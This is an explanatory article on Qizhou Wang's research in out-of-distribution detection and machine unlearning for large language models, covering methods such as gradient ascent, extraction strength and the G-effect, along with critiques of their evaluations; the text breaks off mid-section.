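# Qizhou Wang's research on machine unlearning in large language models

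## Who is Qizhou Wang, and what are out-of-distribution detection and machine unlearning?

Qizhou Wang is a machine-learning researcher who works on out-of-distribution (OOD) detection and machine unlearning. OOD detection means recognising inputs that belong to none of the classes a classifier has learned. Machine unlearning means removing chosen knowledge from a trained model without retraining it from the start. Wang's recent work applies unlearning to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Developers may want to remove private details, copyrighted text or knowledge that would help someone do harm from these models.

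According to Wang's homepage, they began a doctorate in computer science at Hong Kong Baptist University in 2021, under Bo Han. They visited RIKEN AIP, a Japanese research centre for artificial intelligence, in 2024, and worked remotely with Kilian Weinberger's group at Cornell University in 2025. Hong Kong Baptist University awarded the doctorate on 27 June 2025, and in 2026 Wang became a postdoctoral researcher at RIKEN AIP in Tokyo, under Masashi Sugiyama. Other researchers publish under the same name, so the homepage is the safest guide to which papers are Wang's. Nearly all of Wang's papers have co-authors.

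Wang's doctoral thesis, *Towards Trustworthy Machine Learning via Detection and Removal of Harmful Outputs* (2025), joins the two subjects under the aim stated in its title, though their techniques mostly differ. The abstract of a January 2025 talk explains the link (RIKEN AIP, *Imperfect Information Learning Team Seminar*, 2025). A classifier can behave undesirably when it receives an input unlike anything in its training data, so the remedy is to detect such inputs. In a language model, the undesirable knowledge is in the parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, so the remedy is to change them.

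### How a classifier can flag an unfamiliar input

An image classifier assigns each image to one of a fixed list of classes. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, has ten classes, including cats, trucks and aeroplanes. A classifier trained only on CIFAR-10 will still assign one of those ten classes to a photograph of a house number, and it may do so with high confidence.

An OOD detector computes a score $s(x)$ for the input $x$ and compares it with a threshold. If the score reaches the threshold, the system treats the input as familiar and returns the classifier's answer. Otherwise, it flags the input and withholds the answer.

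Two common scores use the classifier's logits, the raw numbers $f_k(x)$ that it produces for each class $k$ before converting them into probabilities. Softmax scoring takes the probability of the likeliest class:

$$s_{\text{softmax}}(x)=\max_k \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}$$

Free-energy scoring skips the conversion and adds up the logits on an exponential scale:

$$s_{\text{energy}}(x)=\log\sum_k e^{f_k(x)}$$

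The difference matters because softmax depends only on the gaps between logits. In a classifier with three classes, logits of 2, −3 and −3 give a top probability of about 0.99, and so do logits of 12, 7 and 7. Their free-energy scores, however, are about 2 and 12. An input that produces low logits can therefore get a high softmax score but a low free-energy score.

Researchers often report a detector's errors as FPR95. They set the threshold so that 95% of familiar images pass, and FPR95 is the percentage of unfamiliar images that also pass. Lower is better, and a detector whose scores carried no information would have an FPR95 of about 95.

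### Watermarking a classifier's inputs

Retraining a classifier to be a better detector costs money, and nobody knows in advance which unfamiliar images it will be given. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2022) tried to avoid both problems in *Watermarking for Out-of-distribution Detection*. They learned one fixed pattern, the same size as an input image, and added it to every image before classification, leaving the classifier itself unchanged. The method is unrelated to the watermarks that record where a picture or a text came from.

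The idea comes from model reprogramming, in which researchers give a trained network a new job by altering only its inputs. Earlier work had turned a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, into a classifier of biomedical images in this way. Wang and colleagues wanted the new job to be OOD detection, and they chose the pattern $w$ to minimise a sum of two losses:

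$$\sum_i \ell^{\text{ID}}(x_i+w,\,y_i)\;+\;\beta\sum_j \ell^{\text{OOD}}(\epsilon_j+w)$$

Here $x_i$ is a training image with its label $y_i$, $\epsilon_j$ is random noise, and $\beta$ sets the balance between the two losses. The left-hand loss falls when a familiar image plus the pattern scores high, and the right-hand loss falls when the pattern plus noise, with no image, scores low. For softmax scoring, a low score means the classifier spreads its probability evenly over all classes.

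Training begins with a faint random pattern. At each step, the algorithm draws a batch of training images and an equal number of noise samples, adds the current pattern to both, and computes the two losses. It then adjusts each pixel of the pattern slightly to lower the sum of the losses. It calculates these adjustments using a slightly worsened copy of the pattern. This technique, called sharpness-aware minimisation, favours patterns that still work after small changes.

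The training uses no real unfamiliar images, so the method relies on the classifier responding to an unfamiliar photograph plus the pattern much as it responds to noise plus the pattern. The noise helps make this plausible, because the classifier's response to the pattern alone is brittle. On CIFAR-10 with softmax scoring, average FPR95 was 48.71 with the pattern alone and 38.66 with moderate noise added.

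For the main tests, Wang and colleagues used five sets of unfamiliar images: textures, house numbers (the SVHN dataset) and three sets of scenes. Average FPR95 fell for all six combinations of training set and score.

| Familiar images | Score | FPR95 without the pattern | FPR95 with the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Softmax | 55.70 | 42.86 |
| CIFAR-10 | Free energy | 37.67 | 23.69 |
| CIFAR-100 | Softmax | 82.97 | 79.98 |
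| CIFAR-100 | Free energy | 81.61 | 77.07 |
| ImageNet | Softmax | 54.93 | 40.50 |
| ImageNet | Free energy | 52.73 | 43.23 |

The gain is large on CIFAR-10 but modest on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. The detector still performs poorly on CIFAR-100, missing 77.07% of the unfamiliar images.

The averages also hide a case where the pattern made detection worse. With ImageNet as the familiar set and softmax scoring, it raised FPR95 on house numbers from 28.49 to 44.58. With free-energy scoring on the same two datasets, FPR95 fell from 27.60 to 12.85. So whether the pattern helps can depend on the combination of score and unfamiliar images, and no one can choose which unfamiliar images a deployed system will encounter.

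A pattern also doesn't carry over from one dataset to another. When Wang and colleagues applied a pattern learned on CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 with softmax scoring, average FPR95 was 94.79, about what guessing would give and worse than the 82.97 for CIFAR-100 without any pattern.

The patterns also make ordinary classification less accurate. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 94.84% to 93.49% with the free-energy pattern and to 91.85% with the softmax pattern. A system could avoid this by classifying the plain image and scoring the patterned one, but it would have to run the classifier twice.

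### Training on outliers, and where detection stands

Developers who can retrain the classifier have a stronger method, outlier exposure, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues introduced in 2019. They collect auxiliary images from outside the familiar classes and train the classifier to make low-confidence predictions on them. In the watermarking experiments on CIFAR-10, outlier exposure alone reduced average FPR95 with softmax scoring to 20.96, and adding a pattern reduced it only a little further, to 19.06. The method's weakness is that the auxiliary images may look nothing like the ones the classifier receives later.

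Wang's next papers address that gap. In *Out-of-distribution Detection with Implicit Outlier Transformation*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2023) created harder outliers by perturbing the classifier's parameters, which has the same effect as transforming the images. In *Learning to Augment Distributions for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2023) trained on the worst case within a set distance of the auxiliary outliers. In *W-DOE*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2025) added a distance limit to the perturbation method because its unconstrained search had made training unstable. Hu, Wang and Liu (2026) used "wild" outlier collections, which contain familiar classes by mistake, and estimated which images really were outliers.

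The distribution paper gives the reason for all this effort in one inequality. For a classifier with parameters $\hat{w}$ that outlier exposure has trained, Wang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions and with high probability,

$$R_D(\hat{w})\;\le\;\min_w\big(R_I(w)+\alpha R_A(w)\big)+\alpha L\,W(D_O,D_A)+\text{sampling error}$$

$R_D$ is the expected error in real use, on both familiar inputs and real outliers. $R_I$ and $R_A$ are the errors on familiar images and on auxiliary outliers, $\alpha$ weights the outliers, and $L$ measures how sharply the loss can change between similar images. $W(D_O,D_A)$ is the Wasserstein distance between real and auxiliary outliers, roughly the least total effort needed to reshape one collection into the other. The further apart the two are, the weaker the guarantee. Training on every distribution within a radius $\rho$ of the auxiliary outliers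 narrows the distance by $\rho$, but real outliers can lie well beyond that radius. The inequality gives only an upper limit on $R_D$, so it does not prove that a more distant outlier is harder to detect.

The measured gains are still substantial. Wang and colleagues report that, compared with plain outlier exposure, implicit transformation cut average FPR95 by 7.26 points on CIFAR-10, 20.30 on CIFAR-100 and 13.97 on ImageNet. W-DOE cut it by 8.33, 20.27 and 24.55 points respectively, so the distance limit helped mainly on ImageNet.

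The papers make only a general claim about safety, describing OOD detection as a way to handle anomalies in safety-critical uses. Wang and colleagues give self-driving cars, medical analysis and financial security as examples. The evidence comes from image benchmarks, including some medical images, rather than from tests in working vehicles or hospitals.

Researchers disagree about whether benchmark gains of this kind make a detector reliable. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that a classifier's uncertainty measures how hard it is to choose between the known classes, not whether the input belongs to any of them. A cat-and-dog classifier may be uncertain about a blurred cat, even though cats are a known class. It will also confidently label an aeroplane as a cat or a dog if the aeroplane happens to have the features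 that separate the two.

To support this, Li and colleagues took classifiers trained on ImageNet and trained a further linear classifier on their internal features for both familiar and unfamiliar images, information that a real detector would not have. It still could not separate the two cleanly on the harder collections, so no method that relies on those features could. They also find that neither outlier exposure nor larger models and datasets remove the mismatch. Their objection does not invalidate Wang's measured improvements, but it weakens the hope that better scores and better outliers will eventually close the gap.

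### What unlearning asks of a language model

A classifier can fail on an unfamiliar image because it never learned about anything similar, but the trouble with a language model is often something it learned too well. A model trained on web text can sometimes reproduce personal details or copyrighted passages, or give instructions useful for a crime. Machine unlearning tries to remove this knowledge from the model. Developers can instead train the model to answer such requests differently, but Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* that this can be costly, may require carefully made examples of good and bad answers, and may not be robust.

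It has two goals. Removal means that the model loses the knowledge in the target data, the examples whose content it should no longer hold. Retention means that it keeps everything else. Wang and colleagues write these as conditions on a risk $\mathcal{R}$, a measure of error that is low when the model predicts a text well:

$$\mathcal{R}(D_u;\theta_u)\gg\mathcal{R}(D_u;\theta_o)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathcal{R}(D_t\setminus D_u;\theta_u)\le\mathcal{R}(D_t\setminus D_u;\theta_o)$$

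The target data is $D_u$, and the rest of the training data is $D_t\setminus D_u$. The original model has parameters $\theta_o$, and the unlearned model has parameters $\theta_u$. Unlearning should sharply increase the model's error on the target data without increasing its error on anything else.

Under the older definition of machine unlearning, a model should behave as if it had never trained on the target data. For example, a language model that had never trained on a certain novelist's books would still get some questions about their plots right, from the titles or by luck, so a model that has unlearned the books should do equally well. Wang and colleagues instead pursue full removal, which means erasing as much of the target knowledge as possible. They add that the two standards usually lead to similar results in their experiments.

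The practical argument for full removal is that retraining a large model just for comparison is rarely affordable. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) rules out the retrained model as a direct reference and defines success as no longer memorising the target content while preserving the rest. *Large Language Model Unlearning* (2023) had already dropped the comparison, and it accepts even unreadable strings as output for copyrighted material. The standard matters more for hazardous knowledge than for a novel, because a model that never read a particular document might still infer its contents from others, and someone worried about misuse will care about what the model can do. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) accordingly aims to remove both the influence of data and the capability that came from it.

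A refusal is not enough under either standard, because a model that declines to answer may still hold the knowledge. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) states that refusal alone does not establish removal. Distinguishing refusal from removal requires tests that go beyond asking the model a question, and Wang has also worked on such tests.

### Gradient ascent, gradient difference and TOFU

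The simplest unlearning method runs training backwards. A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) given the tokens before it, and the product of these is the probability $p(s;\theta)$ of a whole text $s$. Ordinary training raises the probability of the training texts. Gradient ascent (GA) lowers it for the target texts $s_u$:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{s_u\sim D_u}\,\log p(s_u;\theta)$$

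GA gets its name because it climbs the usual training loss, $-\log p$, instead of descending it. The formula has no stopping point. If the probability of a target answer falls from one half to one in a hundred, its logarithm falls from about −0.7 to −4.6. At one in a million it is −13.8, and it can keep falling without limit, long after the model has stopped producing the answer. GA also has no term for retention. In practice, it tends to cause excessive unlearning, which is removal so strong that it damages the model's other abilities. In much of his later work, Wang looks for objectives that avoid this.

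Gradient difference (GD) adds the missing term. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, write it as

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_u)\sim D_u}\,\ell(y_u\mid x;\theta)\;+\;\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_t\setminus D_u}\,\ell(y\mid x;\theta)$$

where $\ell(y\mid x;\theta)=-\log p(y\mid x;\theta)$ is the ordinary loss for answer $y$ to prompt $x$. Minimising the left-hand part is GA. The right-hand part is normal training on retain data, examples that stand for what the model should still know, and $\lambda$ sets how much retention counts. The layout resembles outlier exposure, which also pairs a loss on data to keep with a loss on data to push away. But the outlier loss reaches its minimum once the classifier spreads its probability evenly, whereas the GA part of GD has no minimum. A larger $\lambda$ pulls harder against it without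 giving it one.

To test such methods, researchers need knowledge whose source they control. TOFU, which Pratyush Maini and colleagues released in 2024, contains 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors, 4,000 pairs in all. Researchers first train a language model on the whole set, so that it learns facts it could not have learned elsewhere. They then try to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the set (2, 10 or 20 authors) while retaining the rest. Wang and colleagues used all three sizes with Phi-1.5 and Llama-2-7B.

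Because the authors in TOFU are fictitious, the experimenter knows exactly which examples the model learned each fact from, and can train a comparison model without them using little compute. The source data is seldom so easy to identify in real requests. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* points out that a fact or a capability may come from records nobody can identify, and that a convenient set of target data can leave some of them out. Success on TOFU is thus evidence about forgetting a short, known list of recently learned facts. Knowledge of how to make a pathogen more dangerous, by contrast, would be spread across textbooks, papers and web pages in the model's main training data, mixed in with the biology it is supposed to keep.

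## How can one tell whether a language model has unlearned something?

A wrong answer or a refusal is weak evidence that a model has lost the target knowledge. In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) cite work by Jai Doshi and Asa Cooper Stickland in which paraphrasing the questions could raise the scores of supposedly unlearned models tenfold.

In *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, which first appeared in June 2024, Wang and colleagues argue that common unlearning scores measure a model's surface behaviour rather than the knowledge stored in its parameters. They also argue that these scores don't show which method is better when one removes more knowledge and another retains more. Their framework, "unlearning with control", combines a more robust score with a way to bring models to similar levels of retention before comparing them.

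### TOFU's own scores

TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors, has one score for removal and one for retention. The removal score, forget quality (FQ), compares the unlearned model with a model that never trained on the target authors. For each question about those authors, researchers compute a truth ratio, which is the average probability the model gives to several false answers divided by the probability it gives to a correct one, with an adjustment for length. They then compare the two models' truth ratios with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard check of whether two sets of numbers follow different distributions. FQ is the p-value of that test. A value near 1 counts as success because the test found no difference between the models, while a value of 0.001 means they clearly differ.

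A p-value also depends on the number of questions. The 1% task has 40 and the 10% task has 400, so the same underlying difference will usually give a lower FQ on the larger task.

*EvoMU* (2026) notes that model utility (MU), the retention score, is a harmonic mean of nine metrics. These come from measuring the probability of the right answer, its word overlap with the model's answer, and the truth ratio on each of three sets: the remaining invented authors, real authors and general facts. Low values dominate a harmonic mean, so eight scores of 0.9 and one of 0.01 give an MU of about 0.08.

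Wang and colleagues chose not to use forget quality (FQ) because it needs a retrained model. They wanted a score that could measure both removal and retention on any task, without specially written prompts.

### Extraction strength

They considered five candidate metrics. Perplexity is high when the model gives the correct answer a low probability. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words, gaps allowed, that the model's answer shares with the correct one. Exact memorisation is the share of tokens the model predicts correctly, given all the true tokens before each one. KL divergence measures how far the model's predictions have moved from those of the original model.

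The fifth candidate, extraction strength (ES), comes from a 2021 study by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues on extracting training data from language models. It depends on how much of an answer someone must supply before the model completes the rest word for word:

$$\mathrm{ES}=1-\frac{1}{|y|}\min\big\{k:\ f([x,y^{\le k}];\theta)=y^{>k}\big\}$$

Here $y$ is the correct answer to prompt $x$, $|y|$ is its length in tokens, $y^{\le k}$ is its first $k$ tokens and $y^{>k}$ is the remainder. The function $f$ gives the text the model produces by choosing the most likely token at every step. If the first 3 tokens of a 10-token answer are enough for the model to produce the other 7, ES is 0.7. After successful unlearning, average ES should be low on target data and high on retain data.

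Wang and colleagues computed each score before and after four stress tests: jailbreak prompts, readouts from the model's intermediate layers, brief retraining on the target data, and random noise in the reference text. They did this for all 24 combinations of two models, three target sizes and four unlearning methods.

They reason that a jailbreak can change a model's output without changing the knowledge stored in it. Such an attack may shift the scores, but if the scores track knowledge, the models should stay in roughly the same order. They therefore measured the linear correlation between scores before and after each attack. The table shows this correlation for target data and then for retain data.

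| Stress test | Perplexity | Exact memorisation | ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak prompts | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.99 / 0.98 |
| Intermediate layers | 0.73 / −0.01 | 0.91 / 0.93 | 0.92 / 0.84 |
| Brief retraining | 0.70 / 0.12 | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.75 / 0.68 |
| Noise | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.91 / 0.91 | 0.96 / 0.97 |

ROUGE-L was the least robust metric under retraining, jailbreaks and noise, and KL divergence behaved much like perplexity. Wang and colleagues chose extraction strength (ES), mainly because it was the most robust under retraining and, for target data, when they probed the model's intermediate layers.

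The evidence for choosing ES over exact memorisation is weaker than this choice suggests. Wang and colleagues argue that jailbreaks and layer readouts deserve the most weight, because a good test should not change what the model knows, and retraining does. On those two tests, exact memorisation does at least as well as ES in three of the four comparisons. ES has its clearest advantage under retraining. With only 24 combinations, a gap as small as the one between 0.75 and 0.70 could be due to chance.

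### Does ES measure knowledge?

A high correlation also doesn't show that the knowledge is gone. Suppose several unlearned models have ES scores between 0 and 0.4, and a jailbreak raises every score by 0.2. The correlation between the scores before and after the jailbreak is 1, yet every model reveals more of the target text than its first score indicated.

A stronger test needs models already known to have or lack the facts in question. Dorna and colleagues, whose team includes TOFU's lead author, Pratyush Maini, built one with Llama-3.2 1B and the 10% TOFU task. They trained 30 models on the target facts, in forms such as biographies and paraphrases, and 30 on similar material without those facts. They then used AUC to measure how well each of 12 scores separated the two groups. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen model with the knowledge scores higher than one without it, so 0.5 is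 no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. ES reached 0.92, compared with 0.90 for exact memorisation and 0.79 for ROUGE. The truth ratio did best, at 0.95.

Dorna and colleagues also tested whether a finding of successful unlearning still holds after the model is quantised or retrained on the target data. Quantisation stores the parameters at lower precision and should not bring knowledge back. For retraining, they compared the unlearned model's gain with that of a model that had never learned the facts. If retraining raises ES by 0.4 in the unlearned model and by 0.2 in the comparison model, the ratio is 0.5, and the unlearned model's larger gain suggests that it still had some of the knowledge. ES scored 0.95 for quantisation and 0.68 for retraining.

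ES had the highest combined score at 0.85, ahead of exact memorisation at 0.80 and the truth ratio at 0.73. This supports ES better than the original correlations do, because it checks ES against known facts about the models. Still, the 0.68 suggests that a model with a low ES can retain knowledge that returns quickly. We can't tell from this result whether ES failed to detect that knowledge or the unlearning methods left it easy to recover. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the same ambiguity in their own tests.

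ES also did well in a later comparison. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) applied the same kind of test to 20 scores and 150 unlearned models. ES reached 0.875 overall, but a new score, UDS, ranked first. UDS uses activation patching, which copies internal activations from one run of a model into another.

ES can understate what a model remembers, because a single late error lowers it sharply. If a model gets only the ninth token of a ten-token answer wrong, someone must supply nine tokens before it completes the answer correctly, so ES is 0.1, while exact memorisation is 0.9. The wrong token could be a harmless synonym, and the model may already have stated the fact by then.

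ES can also overstate how much a model remembers. Suppose that the third token names an author's birthplace and the other nine are routine wording. A model that gets only the birthplace wrong has an ES of 0.7, even though it has lost the one fact in the answer. ES does not distinguish tokens that carry the targeted information from function words and punctuation that a model would produce anyway, a distinction that Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion (2026) make in *Learning What to Forget*.

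ES depends heavily on the wording of the answer. Before any unlearning, Llama-2-7B had an ES of 0.8307 on the target answers of the 10% task, but only 0.3099 on paraphrased versions. Reporting both figures, as Wang and colleagues do throughout, helps, but a model with a low ES on either version may still express the fact in other words. *EvoMU* uses "extraction strength" for a different quantity, based on the probability of the answer under several prompts, so its scores are not directly comparable.

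Other criticism concerns the benchmarks themselves. In *Position*, Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) made simple, benign changes to popular benchmarks and found cases where supposedly removed information was still accessible. In other cases, unlearning had damaged retained knowledge far more than the original benchmark indicated. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* adds that a model can still infer a removed fact from related information. For example, a model that no longer completes a sentence about someone's nationality might infer it from their birthplace and schooling. ES would miss this because it checks each answer separately.

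A low ES can also mean that the model is broken. A model that produces gibberish completes no answers, so its ES is zero regardless of what it knows. Target ES is therefore informative only alongside retain ES, which leads to the second complaint, about comparing methods.

### Comparing methods at similar retention

On the 10% task, gradient ascent (GA) cut Llama-2-7B's target ES from 0.8307 to 0.0000, but it also cut retain ES from 0.8277 to 0.0000. Negative preference optimisation (NPO), a newer objective whose updates weaken as the target text becomes less likely, left target ES at 0.1623 and retain ES at 0.6939.

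Wang and colleagues make such results comparable by mixing the original model with the unlearned one, parameter by parameter:

$$\theta_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_o+\alpha\,\theta_u$$

At $\alpha=0$ the mixture is the original model $\theta_o$, and at $\alpha=1$ it is the unlearned model $\theta_u$. A binary search finds the largest $\alpha$ that keeps retain ES above a floor, set at 90% of the original level for Llama-2-7B and 95% for Phi-1.5. The search starts at $\alpha=0.5$, moves to 0.75 if that mixture passes or 0.25 if it fails, and keeps halving the interval. The best method is the one whose mixture has the lowest target ES.

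Developers could instead adjust the training settings until retention matched, but they would have to repeat the unlearning for each attempt. Wang and colleagues also found that results varied erratically with those settings, whereas ES changed smoothly with $\alpha$.

The table shows their results for Llama-2-7B after mixing. KL regularisation is GA plus a penalty for drifting from the original model's predictions on retain data. Preference optimisation (PO) trains the model to give a replacement answer such as "I don't know", and representation misdirection (RMU) disturbs the model's internal activations on target text.

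| Method | Target ES, 5% task | Retain ES, 5% task | Target ES, 10% task | Retain ES, 10% task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.7735 | 0.8277 | 0.8307 | 0.8277 |
| GA | 0.7033 | 0.7780 | 0.4916 | 0.7015 |
| Gradient difference (GD) | 0.3385 | 0.7432 | 0.0980 | 0.7771 |
| KL regularisation | 0.0953 | 0.7207 | 0.2791 | 0.7765 |
| NPO | 0.1104 | 0.7207 | 0.3700 | 0.7769 |
| PO | 0.5496 | 0.7715 | 0.7397 | 0.7543 |
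| RMU | 0.4034 | 0.7112 | 0.7526 | 0.7874 |

GD, which adds ordinary training on retain data to GA, does best on the 10% task, while KL regularisation does best on the 5% task, just ahead of NPO. Plain GA appeared to remove the target knowledge completely before mixing, but it leaves most of that knowledge in place once the model has to remain usable.

But the mixtures don't retain equally. The floor for Llama-2-7B is about 0.745, and four of the six methods fall below it on the 5% task. On the 10% task, retain ES ranges from 0.7015 to 0.7874. One possible cause is the published search procedure, which returns the last mixture it tried even if that mixture failed. These shortfalls are too small to explain the widest gaps in the table, but they make narrow wins hard to trust.

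The position of the floor matters more because it can change how the methods rank. In Wang and colleagues' figures for Llama-2-7B on the 5% task, GA has the third-lowest target ES of the six methods with a floor of 40% or 60%, but the highest with a floor of 90%. This contradicts their statement that the ranking stays the same when they change the floor. The best method can therefore depend on how much damage a developer will tolerate.

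Mixing also restores target knowledge. On the 10% task, it raised target ES from 0.0308 to 0.2791 for KL regularisation and from 0.0000 to 0.7526 for RMU. Wang and colleagues say some compromise on removal is inevitable, and they choose the largest $\alpha$ to limit it. They also suggest mixing as a practical way to preserve a model's performance, even after plain GA. On the 5% task, though, the GA mixture had a target ES of 0.7033, against 0.7735 before unlearning, so very little of the target knowledge had been removed.

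### Do older methods keep up with newer ones?

Wang and colleagues conclude that methods built on gradient ascent, which researchers had often dismissed as ineffective, can match or beat newer ones after careful tuning. The results for GD and KL regularisation on Llama-2-7B support this.

Results for the smaller Phi-1.5 are less consistent. On its 1% task, NPO did best, with a target ES of 0.1259, against 0.2123 for KL regularisation and 0.3449 for GD. On the 10% task, GD barely changed ES for the original wording, from 0.5299 to 0.4935, yet it cut ES for paraphrased answers from 0.1843 to 0.0345, the lowest of the six methods. GA showed the opposite pattern on the 5% task, with the lowest ES for the original wording, at 0.2958, but an almost unchanged paraphrased score, at 0.2349 against 0.2374 before. Wang and colleagues attribute GA's result to overfitting and conclude that an objective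 needs a retention term.

They also challenge the assumption that forgetting more data is harder, reporting that the 5% task was harder than the 10% task. On paraphrased answers, all six methods left Llama-2-7B with a higher target ES at 5% than at 1% or 10%, but on the original wording only GA and GD did.

Much of the ranking depends on tuning. GD's winning score of 0.0980 on the 10% task with Llama-2-7B used a retention weight of 2. Its score was 0.2926 with a weight of 1 and 0.3178 with a weight of 4, both close to the 0.2791 for KL regularisation. Wang and colleagues chose their settings using the same scores they report, so an isolated good result like this one may be partly luck.

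Tuning also helps NPO, the newer method. On the 5% task, raising its retention weight from 1, the value its inventors had suggested, to 20 cut target ES from 0.6062 to 0.1104. A weight of 50 cut it to 0.0443, lower than at any weight tested for GD or KL regularisation. The experiments are thus strong evidence that untuned comparisons mislead, but weaker evidence that the older objectives are as good as NPO.

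Wang and colleagues used the same framework to test small changes to training, and they recommend temperature scaling as a default, which rescales the logits before the model converts them into probabilities. They apply it only to the part of the objective that removes knowledge. With KL regularisation on Llama-2-7B's 10% task, it reduced target ES from 0.2791 to 0.0730. But retain ES also fell, from 0.7765 to 0.6851, so some of the gain may come from weaker retention. On the 5% task, temperature scaling worsened target ES from 0.0953 to 0.1406 but improved the score for paraphrased answers from 0.1516 to 0.0399. Stopping training after two passes through the data instead of five did better on that task, with 0.0231 on the original wording and 0.0144 on paraphrases.

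Dorna and colleagues reached a very different ranking. They gave each of eight methods 27 tuning trials on TOFU and ranked them by the harmonic mean of their scores for forgetting, privacy and utility. SimNPO, a simplified version of NPO, came first with 0.53, and RMU was second with 0.52. NPO scored 0.15. GD came last with 0.009, despite having the highest forgetting score (0.97) and a good utility score (0.79).

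GD's privacy score of 0.003 explains this. The privacy tests try to detect whether particular texts were in the training data, and a method scores well if its results resemble those of a model that never saw the target data. GD pushed the probability of the target answers so low that the model no longer resembled one that had never seen them. Dorna and colleagues count this as a failure, but Wang and colleagues adopt a full-removal standard, under which an extremely low probability for target text is not a fault in itself. A harmonic mean of only the forgetting and utility scores would put GD first, with about 0.87, and SimNPO sixth, with about 0.48.

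The 27 tuning trials could not have prevented GD's low score, because Dorna and colleagues chose settings based only on forgetting and utility. They left out privacy because scoring it requires comparison with a retrained model, and they considered it unrealistic to assume that a developer would have one.

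## Why do unlearning methods damage the rest of the model?

A language model stores everything it knows in the same parameters, so removing one fact can disturb others. Scores taken before and after unlearning show how much damage a method did, but not which part of the method caused it. In *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2025, Wang and colleagues looked for the cause in individual training steps. They introduced a measure called the G-effect (gradient effect) and used it to compare existing objectives and design new ones.

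### The G-effect

The gradient of a quantity is the direction in which changing the parameters makes it rise fastest. To minimise an unlearning objective $\mathcal{L}_u$, training repeatedly takes a small step of size $\eta$ against its gradient. A standard first-order approximation then gives the change in the risk $\mathcal{R}$ on any set of data $D$:

$$\mathcal{R}(D;\theta^{(t+1)})-\mathcal{R}(D;\theta^{(t)})\;\approx\;-\eta\,\underbrace{\nabla_\theta\mathcal{R}(D;\theta^{(t)})^{\top}\,\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_u(D_u;\theta^{(t)})}_{\text{G-effect}}$$

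The G-effect is the dot product of the two gradients at step $t$. Wang and colleagues use the ordinary training loss as the risk, so a negative G-effect means the step makes the model worse at predicting $D$. For example, with a step size of 0.00001, a step with a G-effect of −1,000 raises the loss by about 0.01. The G-effect should be strongly negative on target data, because the model is supposed to get worse there, and zero or positive on all other data.

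Both conditions can hold at once if the two kinds of data have different gradients, but no objective that Wang and colleagues tested fully met the second condition.

The G-effect has limits, some of which Wang and colleagues acknowledge. The approximation holds only for small changes to the parameters, and its derivation largely ignores the curvature of the loss. The probability a model gives to a text can also be a misleading guide to what the model knows. *RePAIR* (2026) adds that the G-effect detects damage only on the retain examples chosen for measurement. Because the calculation takes a lot of computation, Wang and colleagues ran it only for Llama-2-7B on TOFU's 5% task, over about 60 training steps.

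### Why gradient ascent goes too far

If $p_i$ is the probability of the $i$-th target token given the ones before it, the gradient that gradient ascent (GA) uses for that token is

$$\nabla_\theta\log p_i=\frac{1}{p_i}\,\nabla_\theta\,p_i$$

The factor $1/p_i$ is 2 when the token's probability is 0.5 and 1,000 when it is 0.001, so GA puts the most weight on tokens that the model has already forgotten. In the experiment, this factor passed $10^{17}$ at around step 30. The G-effect on target data fell to about −350,000, and the G-effect on other data also fell. Before step 20, however, the effect on target data could exceed the damage on other data.

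Because $\nabla_\theta\,p_i$ shrinks as $p_i$ does, a factor of $10^{17}$ does not make the update $10^{17}$ times larger. GA pushes down the target token's logit, the raw score behind its probability, and the gradient with respect to that logit has size $1-p_i$. This grows from nearly 0 when $p_i$ is close to 1 to nearly 1 when the model has forgotten the token. The gradient never exceeds 1, but it also doesn't shrink as the model forgets, so GA has no stopping point.

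Weighted GA corrects this by multiplying each token's term by a power of its own probability:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{s_u\sim D_u}\sum_i p_i^{\alpha}\,\log p_i$$

If training treats the weight $p_i^{\alpha}$ as a constant at each step, the factor $1/p_i$ becomes $p_i^{\alpha-1}$. With $\alpha=5$, the factor is 0.66 at a probability of 0.9, compared with 1.11 for GA, and 0.0001 at a probability of 0.1, compared with 10 for GA. The method therefore concentrates on tokens to which the model still assigns high probability and gives almost no weight to the rest.

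Holding the weight constant is essential. If the gradient also passed through the weight, the objective would be lowest at $p_i=e^{-1/\alpha}$, which is about 0.82 for $\alpha=5$. Training would then raise the probability of any token below 0.82 towards that value, and the model would relearn the text.

Setting $\alpha$ to 0 gives plain GA, while a very high value stops the unlearning too soon. Wang and colleagues say they prefer relatively small values because even 0.1 helped in their G-effect analysis. But when they tuned $\alpha$ for the main experiments, they selected 5 for the two smaller TOFU tasks and 7 for the largest. They describe weighted GA as a form of early stopping. Unlike ordinary early stopping, it acts on each token separately, so tokens that take longer to unlearn can keep changing after others have stopped.

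### Negative preference optimisation

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) comes from a method for training models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. It keeps only the rejected half and treats the target text as the rejected answer:

$$\min_\theta\;\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{s_u\sim D_u}\log\left(1+\left(\frac{p(s_u;\theta)}{p(s_u;\theta_o)}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

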